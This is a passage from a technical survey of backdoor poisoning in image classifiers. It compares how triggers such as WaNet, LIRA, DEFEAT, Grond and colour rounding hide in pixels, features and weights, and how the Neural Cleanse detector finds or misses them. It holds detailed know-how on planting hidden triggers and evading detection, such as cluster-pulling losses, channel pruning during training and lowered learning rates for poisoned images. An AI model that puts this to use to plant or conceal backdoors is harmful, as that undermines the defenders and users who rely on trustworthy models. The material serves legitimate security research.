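A trigger can also keep the total change small by altering very few pixels. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) picked one pixel at random, away from the background, and raised its red, green and blue values by an equal amount, between 0.15 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same pixel in all 1,000 poisoned images, which they added to the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate was high even at 0.15, and accuracy on clean images stayed close to the 91.2% of a network trained without poisoned images.

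At its weakest, this trigger has an L2 distance of about 0.26, close to the chess-board pattern's 0.2, but its L-infinity distance is about thirty times that of the pattern. A viewer who looks at the right spot may notice the pixel, while no single spot stands out in the chess-board pattern.

With only one pixel changed, the network cannot add up thousands of small changes, so it must detect the pixel by its contrast with the pixels around it. Two observations fit this explanation. In the benchmark study, changing a nearby pixel in the opposite direction also triggered the backdoor with very high probability, which would be odd if the network had learned only that one position should be bright. And when Xiang and colleagues spread the change over four random pixels, altering one colour channel in each, the ASR varied widely from pattern to pattern at low strengths. They suspect that some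 of those pixels lay in areas that were noisy in most images. At an L2 distance of 0.6, the four-pixel attack became reliable, with an average ASR of 97.8%.

Changing one pixel can also mislead a network that has no backdoor. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper on one-pixel backdoors, cites an earlier adversarial attack that succeeded on 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images this way.

That attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong answer, whereas the backdoors in *One Pixel is All I Need* have to make it output the class the attacker chose.

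### Faintness, poisoning rate and attack success

An attacker with a fainter pattern can usually make up for it with more poisoned images. Chen and colleagues measured this on a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 photographs. They also let the attacker use one blend ratio for the training images, which someone might inspect, and another at test time. These are their results for the Hello Kitty picture:

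| Blend ratio in training | Poisoned images | ASR at test ratio 0.1 | ASR at test ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% |
| 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% |
| 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% |

Poisoning more images and using a stronger trigger at test time both raised the ASR in every row. *A4O* (2025) also found that the ASR falls as the attacker weakens the test trigger below its training strength. But the stronger training pattern gave a lower ASR than the fainter one in all four comparisons.

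Flynn and colleagues offer an explanation. In their linear model, the weight that training gives to the trigger direction is roughly

Aa / (B + Ca²),

where a is the trigger's strength in training and A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on a. When a is small, the poisoned images barely differ from clean ones and the network has little to learn from. When a is large, a tiny weight is enough to classify them as the attacker wants, so training stops there, and a weaker trigger at test time then produces too small a response. The best strength is √(B/C), and it falls as the attacker poisons a larger share of the images. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved in the same way: with a 2 × 2 patch of fixed strength at test time, the ASR first rose with training strength and then declined.

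This is consistent with Wang, Kundu and colleagues' conclusion that larger triggers are more successful, because their attacker uses the same strength in training and at test time. In their experiments with a BadNets patch, the ASR rose with the patch's pixel value and reached 99% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a value of 30 out of 255.

A very faint training pattern can also lower accuracy on clean images. The poisoned images are then almost identical to clean ones but have different labels, so a network that fits them will make some mistakes on clean images. With 1,154 poisoned faces, accuracy fell from 97.83% to 95.59% at a blend ratio of 0.02, but only to 97.22% at 0.05. Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the strength of the training trigger.

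The choice of pattern also matters. At a blend ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could plainly see Hello Kitty in a photograph but found random noise hard to notice. The noise was also harder for the network to learn. With 115 poisoned images blended at 0.2, the attack reached an ASR of 97.4% only when the test images were blended at 0.5.

### What a plain background changes

Most of an MNIST image is pure black, which makes a trigger easier to learn but harder to hide. The always-black pixels near the edge cause no interference, so a filter that uses only those pixels could detect a change of any size. The ratio of 0.9 in the worked example therefore understates how detectable a pattern is when it reaches them. Clipping works against the attacker because subtracting from black does nothing, so about half of a ± pattern disappears on the background and the rest shows up as scattered, slightly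 lighter dots.

Texture in a photograph helps to mask such dots, but a black background has none. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that their trigger may be less effective on small black-and-white images, because it has to be stronger there and is easier to see. By SSIM, their triggered images are closer to the originals on CIFAR-10 (0.968 at m = 6) than on MNIST (0.864 at m = 10), but by LPIPS the MNIST images are closer.

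Colour rounding avoids the problem because 0 and 255 are both among the levels it keeps. On MNIST it alters only the grey edges of the pen strokes, and those changes were enough for an ASR of 99.8%. A program that checked whether the always-black pixels were still black would detect an additive pattern that covered them, but not colour rounding.

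## Triggers computed separately for each image

A fixed trigger is the same in every image, so a defender who collects enough triggered images can recover it by averaging, however faint it is. Suppose the attacker adds or subtracts 2 levels out of 255 (0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1) at each pixel of some CIFAR-10 images, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Nobody could find the pattern in one image, but averaging 5,000 triggered images and subtracting the average of a much larger set of clean images from the same classes leaves random variation of only about 0.25/√5,000 = 0.0035 at each pixel, less than half the strength of the pattern. A filter can also destroy a fixed pattern, as blurring did with the checkerboard of Yang and colleagues. A program can also search for a single change that works on every image.

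A defence called STRIP exploits the same weakness. It blends an incoming image with several clean ones and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A fixed trigger often survives the blending and keeps the prediction constant, which suggests a backdoor. Blending tends to break a trigger that is a function g of the image because, as Doan, Lao and colleagues point out in *LIRA* (2021), g(x₁) + g(x₂) need not equal g(x₁ + x₂).

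When the trigger differs from image to image, the network has to learn the rule that produces it instead of a single fixed pattern, which is harder. Most of the attacks below therefore assume that the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model.

### Warping the image

WaNet, the warping attack from the comparison of visibility measures, moves the content of an image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker starts with a coarse k × k grid of random arrows R, whose horizontal and vertical parts lie between −1 and 1, and scales them to a chosen strength s:

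P = s · R / mean|R|.

Smooth interpolation turns this grid into a field M with one arrow for every pixel. Each pixel of the warped image takes its value from the point in the original that its arrow points to. That point usually falls between pixels, so the value is a weighted average of the nearest four. The experiments in *WaNet* used k = 4 and s = 0.5, and the warp was almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75.

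The same warp changes different pixels in different images because it alters edges and leaves flat areas as they were. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 40, 40, 200, 200 and is sampled a quarter of a pixel to the right, each new value is three quarters of the old one plus a quarter of its right-hand neighbour. The row becomes 40, 80, 200, 200, so only the pixel at the edge changes, by 40 levels. WaNet's trigger is still only partly sample-specific, because the field M is the same for all images.

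Ordinary poisoning with warped images produced a high ASR, but the network had taken a shortcut. It responded to small pixel-level traces of the interpolation instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a model for small triggers, found a few scattered points that set off the backdoor. The attack therefore uses three kinds of training image:

- with probability 0.7, the image and its label stay as they are;
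- with probability 0.1, the image gets the warp M and the target label;
- with probability 0.2, the image gets M plus random noise in the arrows, and keeps its true label.

Because interpolation traces now appear with both true and false labels, they no longer predict the target class, and the network has to learn the particular field.

On MNIST, the attack success rate was 99.86% and clean accuracy was 99.52%. On CIFAR-10, they were 99.55% and 94.15%, and the network still classified 93.55% of images correctly when they carried a warp other than the trigger. When the researchers displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the network still assigned 96% to the target class.

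WaNet's results were less consistent in later runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, at half the original poisoning rate, and its attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The rates for BadNets, Blend and colour rounding varied by less than half a percentage point under the same conditions. On a small vision transformer, WaNet reached only 22%.

### Training the trigger and the classifier together

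In WaNet the attacker picks the warp first and then teaches it to the network. In LIRA, a second network, the generator, learns the trigger while the classifier learns to respond to it. The triggered image is

T(x) = x + g(x), with |g(x)ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where g(x) is the generator's output for image x. With L for cross-entropy, the classifier's training minimises

Σ [½ L(f(x), y) + ½ L(f(T(x)), t)],

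and the generator's training minimises the sum of L(f(T(x)), t) alone. Both kinds of training reduce the loss on triggered images, so the generator drifts towards noise that the classifier can easily pick up, and the classifier becomes more sensitive to that noise.

Doan and colleagues keep two copies of the generator so that the classifier doesn't have to learn a trigger that changes at every step. The classifier trains for one pass through the data on triggers from a frozen copy while the other copy is updated. The updated copy then replaces the frozen one. After 50 passes, they freeze the generator for good and train only the classifier.

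LIRA set ε to 0.005, about 1.3 levels out of 255. The attack success rate was 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 99% and 94%, the same as for networks trained without an attack. In the harder all-to-all attack, LIRA's success rate was 99% on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% and 93% for WaNet.

Doan and colleagues also repeated *WaNet*'s human test. People accepted 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the genuine ones as genuine, so they could not tell the two apart. The comparison's figures for older attacks are identical to those in *WaNet*, which suggests that the team did not rerun those tests and that different people may have judged the different attacks.

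*Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, by Doan, Lao and colleagues, reports that the attack still worked almost perfectly at ε = 0.002, which is half a level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round such a small change to zero or to a full level, as with the chessboard pattern of Xiang and colleagues. An ASR measured on unrounded images may therefore overstate what an attacker could do with image files.

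### Changing few pixels by one level

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, built their trigger around whole levels from the start. Every pixel value goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same. Their generator looks at the image and gives each pixel value a probability p₊ of going up and p₋ of going down, neither above 0.5. The attacker then draws a random number n between 0 and 1 for each value and applies

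−1 if n < p₋, +1 if n > 1 − p₊, and 0 otherwise.

For instance, with p₋ = 0.02 and p₊ = 0.30, an n of 0.01 lowers the value, 0.50 leaves it unchanged and 0.80 raises it. Because this rule jumps between outcomes with no slope in between, training cannot adjust the generator through it. Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a tiny network to imitate the rule, then used the network's slopes instead. They kept the trigger sparse by penalizing the number of changes, and doubled the penalty every 20 passes through the data.

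The paper tested its attack on traffic signs and photographs of faces, not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. On traffic signs enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels, the trigger changed 0.73% of the pixel values, about 360 out of 49,152, and the ASR was 99.87%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.06% to 97.61%. On faces, the ASR was 99.96%, but the trigger changed 2.13% of the values, so the paper's headline figure of "less than 1%" holds for only one of its two datasets.

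Keeping the trigger sparse does more to hide it from detection software than from people. Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that separates an image into fine and coarse patterns and checks for unusual amounts of either. It classified 49.7% of the traffic-sign images correctly as clean or triggered, no better than guessing. Without the penalty, the trigger changed close to half of the values, still by only one level each, and the detector was right more than 90% of the time. The network failed to learn the backdoor when the penalty's starting weight was more than about twice the usual value.

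The same detector recognised 94.8% of traffic-sign images in tests of ISSBA, an attack introduced in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (Li, 2021). ISSBA borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained encoder hides a string chosen by the attacker in each image and adapts the changes to that image. Zhong and colleagues found that ISSBA altered more than 90% of the pixel values, by an average of 5 levels on traffic signs, which a program can detect even when people can't see the changes.

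### Two clusters with one label

Even a trigger that nobody can find in the image has to change the values inside the network, or the label would stay the same. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score from a list of values called the image's features. A simple network might have only two features, u for "looks like a frog" and v for "has the trigger", and compute the frog score as u + v. A real frog might have the features (10, 0) and a truck with the trigger (0, 10). Both get a score of 10 and the label "frog", but they are far apart in feature space. A defender who plots the features of every image the network labels "frog" will see two clusters.

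Researchers often measure this separation with the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all images. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for groups that overlap. Tajalli and colleagues computed it on a two-dimensional map of the features of CIFAR-10 images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, BadNets scored 0.51, colour rounding 0.50 and WaNet 0.38. The two nearly invisible triggers thus left clusters much like those of the visible patch. Even WaNet's lower score is partly an artefact, because its triggered images split into subgroups by true class, and this lowers the score without hiding them among the real members of the target class.

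Earlier tests had suggested otherwise. *WaNet* and the LIRA supplement both applied the spectral signature method of Tran and colleagues, which looks along the single direction in which the features vary most, and found clean and triggered images completely mixed along it. But clusters that overlap in one direction can be far apart in another. In the two-feature example, measuring only u + v would not distinguish the frog from the truck.

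### Pulling the clusters together

An attacker who controls the training can add a term to the loss that penalises this separation. Zhong and colleagues use

(mean features of clean target-class images − features of the triggered image)²,

which pulls every triggered image towards the centre of the class it is supposed to join. They tested its effect by cutting neurons that clean images hardly use. In a face classifier trained without the term, cutting 504 neurons brought the ASR down to 23.5% and cost only about 3 percentage points of clean accuracy. With the term, they could not remove the backdoor without damaging clean accuracy as well.

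Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, compare each triggered image with its own clean version instead. They attach a small extra classifier h to several inner layers, train these classifiers on clean data and freeze them. During poisoning they add the loss

Σ λₗ |hₗ(zₗ(x)) − hₗ(zₗ(T(x)))|,

where zₗ is the output of layer l and the weights λₗ add up to one. The loss is small when the inner layers give nearly the same readings with and without the trigger. It pulls against the backdoor itself, which needs the final answer to change, so the attacker has to balance the two. Another attack, from Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, compares whole groups: it penalises the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other.

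Feature hiding can also work with one trigger for all images, as in DEFEAT, which optimises a single faint pattern and adds it to each image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, DEFEAT reached an ASR of 99.98% and a clean accuracy of 92.25%, against 92.33% for a clean network. The feature loss seems to have made the backdoor harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on clean images from ten ImageNet classes, using a second network to guide the inner layers. After 20 passes, DEFEAT still had an ASR of 80%, while WaNet's had fallen to 36% and BadNets' to 7%.

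The paper's visibility figures deserve more caution. Zhao and colleagues limit the pattern's L2 distance to 1 for CIFAR-10, but they report a PSNR of 21.3 decibels. That corresponds to an L2 distance of about 4.8 on images of this size. Training enforces the limit only through a penalty, so the pattern can exceed it, which may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues also report a PSNR of 19.3 decibels for WaNet on CIFAR-10, whereas Tajalli and colleagues measured 31.5.

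Attackers who can change only the training data have cruder methods, such as Adap-Patch, one of the attacks in the study by Tajalli and colleagues. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered images, varies the trigger from image to image, and uses it at full strength only at test time. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, so the network relies less on a separate cluster. In 15 training runs on CIFAR-10, the silhouette score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, and the ASR was at least 80% in 13 of them.

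### Hiding in the weights

A backdoor can also show in a model's weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested 12 attacks, all designed to hide in the image or in feature space, against 17 defences. Defences that prune or adjust the weights easily defeated these attacks, because the backdoors depended on a few prominent neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger. Removing or weakening these neurons left little of the backdoor.

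Xu and Koffas suspect that faint triggers make this worse, because a trigger that changes the pixels less has to rely on more influential features to change the answer. Tajalli and colleagues' measurements fit this for WaNet. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its trigger changed the activity of the last convolutional layer in a CIFAR-10 network by 10.7 on their scale, compared with 3.9 for BadNets and 3.1 for Blend. The measurements fit colour rounding less well. Its value was 8.5 at the same poisoning rate, but at 2% it was slightly lower than the value for BadNets at 0.3%.

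Xu and Koffas designed an attack called Grond to show that an attacker could avoid prominent neurons. Its trigger is one optimised pattern, which the attacker plants by clean-label poisoning. During training, the attacker repeatedly prunes the channels that amplify changes most, so the backdoor can survive only if it is spread over many channels. In their tests, Grond withstood four pruning defences and five retraining defences better than any of 12 earlier attacks. Adding the same pruning step to most of those attacks also made their backdoors harder to remove.

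### Quiet in one place and loud in another

In their study, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli and colleagues measured how much evidence ten attacks leave in the image, the features and the weights. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and their main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They ranked the networks within each dataset by every measure, with 0 for the least evidence and 1 for the most, and averaged the ranks. These are seven of the ten attacks:

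| Attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Colour rounding | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

(DFBA adds no images to the training set. The attacker edits one channel per layer of a finished model.)

Colour rounding leaves the least evidence in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed with each other. Within a dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.69 among image measures, 0.61 among feature measures and 0.50 among weight measures. It was 0.42 between feature and weight measures, −0.09 between image and feature measures and, as already mentioned, −0.28 between image and weight measures.

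The negative correlations are only weak evidence of a trade-off between hiding in the image and hiding inside the network. Several of the 76 networks carry the same attack, so they are not independent. When Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole attacks, the correlation between image and weight measures over all datasets was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07. They have firmer evidence that measures agree more within a space than across spaces, with an average correlation 0.50 higher (interval 0.28 to 0.62). The faintness of a trigger is therefore a poor guide to whether the backdoor is well or poorly hidden inside the network.

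A network can also look clean because the attack failed. On Imagenette, colour rounding at a low poisoning rate produced one of the study's smallest responses to the trigger, but its ASR was 1%. Excluding networks with an ASR below 60% did not change which attack was best hidden in each space. The study has no results for MNIST. It includes only WaNet among the image-dependent attacks described above, so it can't show whether LIRA or the one-level trigger of Zhong and colleagues leaves similar evidence.

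### What a defender can find without the trigger

Most of these measurements require the trigger itself or a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender doesn't have. The only one that can be computed from the weights alone is an upper limit on how strongly any channel can amplify a change. On CIFAR-10, this limit was 6.1 for a clean network, 6.3 for WaNet, 9.4 for colour rounding and 17.8 for DFBA. Retraining the same attack with a new random seed typically changed the value by about 17%, so a defender using only this limit would probably catch DFBA and miss WaNet.

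Defenders can do better by acting on the model. In 2021, *WaNet* stated that no existing algorithm could recognise or mitigate its backdoor, and LIRA also evaded the defences its designers chose to test, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and the pruning of rarely used neurons. Xu and Koffas note that newer methods, which search for a trigger through the network's features, detect WaNet. Together with the pruning results for the 12 earlier attacks, this is good evidence that an invisible trigger does not make a backdoor undetectable. The evidence is weaker for attackers who know these defences and train against them, as Grond's designers did.

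Tajalli and colleagues found almost no trade-off between a trigger's faintness and its success. Colour rounding made the least visible changes and had an ASR close to 100%. But networks whose backdoors were best hidden in the features and weights had lower success rates. Grond reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned half of the target class. On Imagenette, it reached 60.2% at the same poisoning rate and 1.8% when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training images.

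## Recovering a small trigger by optimisation: Neural Cleanse

A defender who has a finished model but no triggered images can still look for the trigger by searching for one change that makes the model give the same answer for images of every class. The best-known search of this kind is Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which *WaNet* and LIRA evaded. It relies on the fact that a backdoor makes the required change much smaller. Making a clean network read every digit as a 4 would mean repainting a good part of each image. If the network has a backdoor to 4 that is triggered by a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, changing those 16 pixels is enough for any digit.

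For each class t, δₜ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model classify images of all other classes as t. If t is the target of a backdoor, δₜ cannot be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is such a change. An attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps the trigger small, so δₜ should be far below the value for any other class. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so they compute δ for every class and look for one that is much smaller than the rest.

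### Searching for a mask and a pattern

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

The pattern gives each pixel a colour, and the mask gives each pixel a blend ratio m between 0 and 1. This is the blending formula from the section on faint patterns, except that the ratio can differ between pixels. Where m = 0 the image is unchanged, and where m = 1 only the pattern remains.

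For each class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ L(f(T(x)), t) + λ Σ mᵢ,

where L is the cross-entropy loss, the first sum runs over the defender's clean images and the second over the pixels of the mask. The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the mask and the pattern, so the procedure is ordinary training turned round.

The second sum is the L1 size of the mask. For a solid patch it is the number of pixels covered, and a half-transparent pixel counts as half. Each unit of mask adds λ to the objective wherever it lies, so a pixel stays in the mask only if it lowers the classification loss by more than that. Pixels that help only a little drop out, which favours small, concentrated triggers. Raising λ shrinks a needlessly large trigger, but raising it too far may leave one that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that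 the trigger sent more than 99% of the clean images to t. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) instead fixes λ at 0.01 and runs 1,000 steps per class.

The search has to run once per class, which is quick for the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 but slow for large face-recognition networks. For one with 1,283 classes, it took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten steps, so they stopped the search early and completed it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random others. This cut the time to 1.3 hours.

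### Deciding which mask is too small

Suppose the search returns these mask sizes for ten classes: 8, 38, 41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 52, 55 and 58. The median is 46.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 38.5, 8.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 11.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 8.15. The smallest mask has an index of 38.5 / 8.15 = 4.7, and the next smallest has an index of 1.0.

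Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this example, it would flag the class with the smallest mask if that mask were below about 30. The standard deviation would be a worse measure of spread because the outlier inflates it to 14.0, which puts the smallest mask only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind the threshold of 2, which is that the mask sizes of untouched classes follow a normal distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its centre, but the defender tests every class, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of classes. If the assumption held exactly, each untouched class would have a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median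 to be flagged. About one in five clean models with ten classes would then raise a false alarm, as would more than 60% of those with 43 classes.

Later tests did find many false alarms. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained ten clean networks on CIFAR-10 and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each. It flagged a class in 28% of the runs. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean networks for traffic signs, a task with 43 classes. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, though, because Yang, Miller and Kesidis got false alarms in 38% of their runs on traffic signs and 90% of those on 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

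Another cause, besides chance, is that some classes have such distinctive features that a small change is enough to suggest them. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a natural trigger, recovered from a CIFAR-10 network, that looks like an airplane and makes the network classify images as airplanes. The search for a trigger minimises the same kind of loss as an attacker's search for a universal adversarial perturbation.

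A recovered trigger's success rate doesn't show whether the trigger is natural or planted, because the search adjusts λ until the trigger works. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored versions of CLIP, a large image-and-text model, and recovered triggers with success rates of about 99% for every class. In the backdoored models, the target class's mask was between 13,000 and 20,000 units smaller than those of other classes, but even the clean models showed a gap of about 7,500.

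### What the original tests found

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in networks for MNIST, traffic signs and two collections of faces, with 65 and 1,283 people. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and they poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images. On MNIST, the ASR was 99.9%, and clean accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 98.9% without the backdoor. They also used two face-recognition networks from an earlier study, the Trojan Attack, in which the trigger was computed to strongly activate chosen neurons.

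All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. In four of the six, the program flagged only the target class. In the other two it also flagged untouched classes, including 23 in the network with 1,283 classes. Most of these searches used the training images, which a buyer usually doesn't have, but searches using half of the test images separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones just as well.

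The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the real ones, with success rates above 97.5%. How closely they resembled the real ones depended on the attack:

| Network | Real trigger (mask size) | Recovered trigger (mask size) | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
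| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one. On MNIST it lacked a few pixels, and on colour images many of its pixels weren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different patch can work better than the real one. The penalty on the mask also removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

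The last column compares how the real and recovered triggers affect neurons inside the network. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity it changed most, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. On MNIST, the two triggers activated mostly the same neurons to a similar degree. The average activity of the neurons most relevant to the backdoor was 1.2 on clean images, 4.2 with the recovered trigger and 4.7 with the real one.

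In the Trojan Attack networks, the recovered triggers were less than a sixth of the size of the real ones, lay elsewhere in the image and activated few of the same neurons. The attack had disturbed many neurons besides the chosen ones, so a wide range of patches could set off the backdoor, and the search returned the smallest it found. The search still identified the right class, but the recovered triggers give little idea of what the attacker's sticker looks like. The mismatch also affects repair, which a later section covers.

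### Triggers that are large, faint or variable

An attacker can defeat the comparison of mask sizes by using a larger trigger. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Beyond 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image, the target class's mask was no smaller than the others. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on the faces of 1,283 people. It depends on how much of an image must change to move it from one untouched class to another, which tends to be more when there are many classes.

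A patch that large is easy to see, and on MNIST it may work even on a network without a backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) used a different search on MNIST networks that could contain triggers of up to 10 × 10 pixels. A patch of that size can redraw the digit, and the search found patches that worked on clean networks as well, most often by turning other digits into an 8.

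Yang, Miller and Kesidis placed random 3 × 3 patches at random positions on CIFAR-10 images, with a poisoning rate of only 0.1%, and Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class in 90% of the runs. *TABOR* (2019), which proposed a competing detector, describes Neural Cleanse as failing almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location vary, which seems too harsh for small patches.

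Neural Cleanse gives mixed results on faint triggers that cover the whole image. It missed the checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues, with an anomaly index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on the ImageNet subset. They attribute the miss to the penalty, which favours changing a few pixels strongly over changing many pixels weakly. But in tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, Neural Cleanse detected a fainter chessboard trigger, with changes of 3 levels out of 255, in every run.

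The mask formula may partly explain this. To move a mid-grey pixel by 10 levels, the search needs a mask value of about 10/127.5 = 0.08, even with a pure black or white pattern. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, that adds up to a mask size of 80. A change of 3 levels needs a mask size of at most 24, while a solid 3 × 3 patch needs 9. A pattern over the whole image therefore has a small mask only if it is very faint. The two attacks also differ in that the checkerboard relies on clean-label poisoning and far fewer poisoned images.

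The mask and pattern are the same for every image, so they cannot reproduce a trigger that changes with the image. Neural Cleanse named the right target in 26% of the runs against WaNet's warp and in none against colour rounding. The 26% means little beside a false-alarm rate of 28%. Yang, Miller and Kesidis made the task hard on purpose, by choosing the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of roughly 90%, but a formula that can't express a warp would struggle at higher rates too. (The next section covers searches that do without the patch.)

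### Several targets, several triggers or a single source

The outlier test works only if most classes have no backdoor. Suppose the attacker in the worked example had planted five backdoors, and the mask sizes were 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 47, 49, 52, 55 and 58. The median is now 29.5 and the scaled deviation 29.7, so the smallest mask has an index of 0.7 and none of the five stands out. In practice, detection failed with a smaller share of classes backdoored. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three target classes out of ten on MNIST, and with traffic signs the test became unreliable beyond eight out of 43. The search still recovered the correct trigger for each target class, so a defender who looked at the masks instead of the index could have found the backdoors.

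All-to-all attacks are even harder for Neural Cleanse. Popovic and colleagues point out that many classes then have small triggers, so the outlier test fails. The search also looks for a trigger that sends all images to one class, and the attacker's trigger doesn't do this.

If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with nine such triggers, white squares in different positions. They had to search for a trigger and repair the network three times before the ASR of all nine fell below 5%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme that tested detectors in successive rounds, still lists multiple triggers for one class as a weakness of trigger inversion, along with the amount of computation it needs. Trigger-inversion methods nevertheless performed acceptably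 in more than half of the rounds.

An attacker can also make the trigger work on images from only one class, say trucks. Then no small change makes the model classify every image as the target class. Wang and colleagues address this by searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches instead of 10 for a model with ten classes. This worked on the one MNIST backdoor they tried.

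Without that remedy, published detection rates for single-source backdoors are far apart. Popovic and colleagues give these for Neural Cleanse, mostly taken from *FreeEagle* (2023), which proposed a detector for defenders who have no clean images at all:

| Trigger and source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 83% | 90% |
| Patch, one class | 23% | 7% |
| Blended, all classes | 90% | 70% |
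| Blended, one class | 13% | 2% |

The false-alarm rate was 0% for the backdoors that work on all classes and 4% to 5% for the others. No detector in the full comparison had a rate above 5%, so the testers probably tuned the thresholds to stay within it. A defender with a single model and a fixed threshold of 2 can't tune the threshold this way, which may be why these false-alarm rates are much lower than the 28% above.

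Yang, Miller and Kesidis, however, detected 94% of single-source patches on CIFAR-10 with the same program. Their other measurements suggest this was because the patch, though meant for one class, also sent 54% of images from untargeted classes to the target, so a search over all images could still find a trigger. They then added triggered images from those other classes with correct labels, to teach the network to ignore the patch there. This leakage fell to 25% and detection to 48%. For a single-pixel trigger, leakage fell from 36% to 4% and detection from 78% to 10%. Neural Cleanse therefore seems to catch a single-source backdoor mainly when the attacker has not suppressed the trigger's effect on other classes.

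An attacker who controls the whole training process can also weaken the signal that Neural Cleanse detects by lowering the learning rate for the poisoned images, so that each one changes the weights less. When Jia and colleagues used a hundredth of the normal rate, about half of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks had an anomaly index below 2. The lower rate also weakens the backdoor itself.

### From one recovered trigger to many

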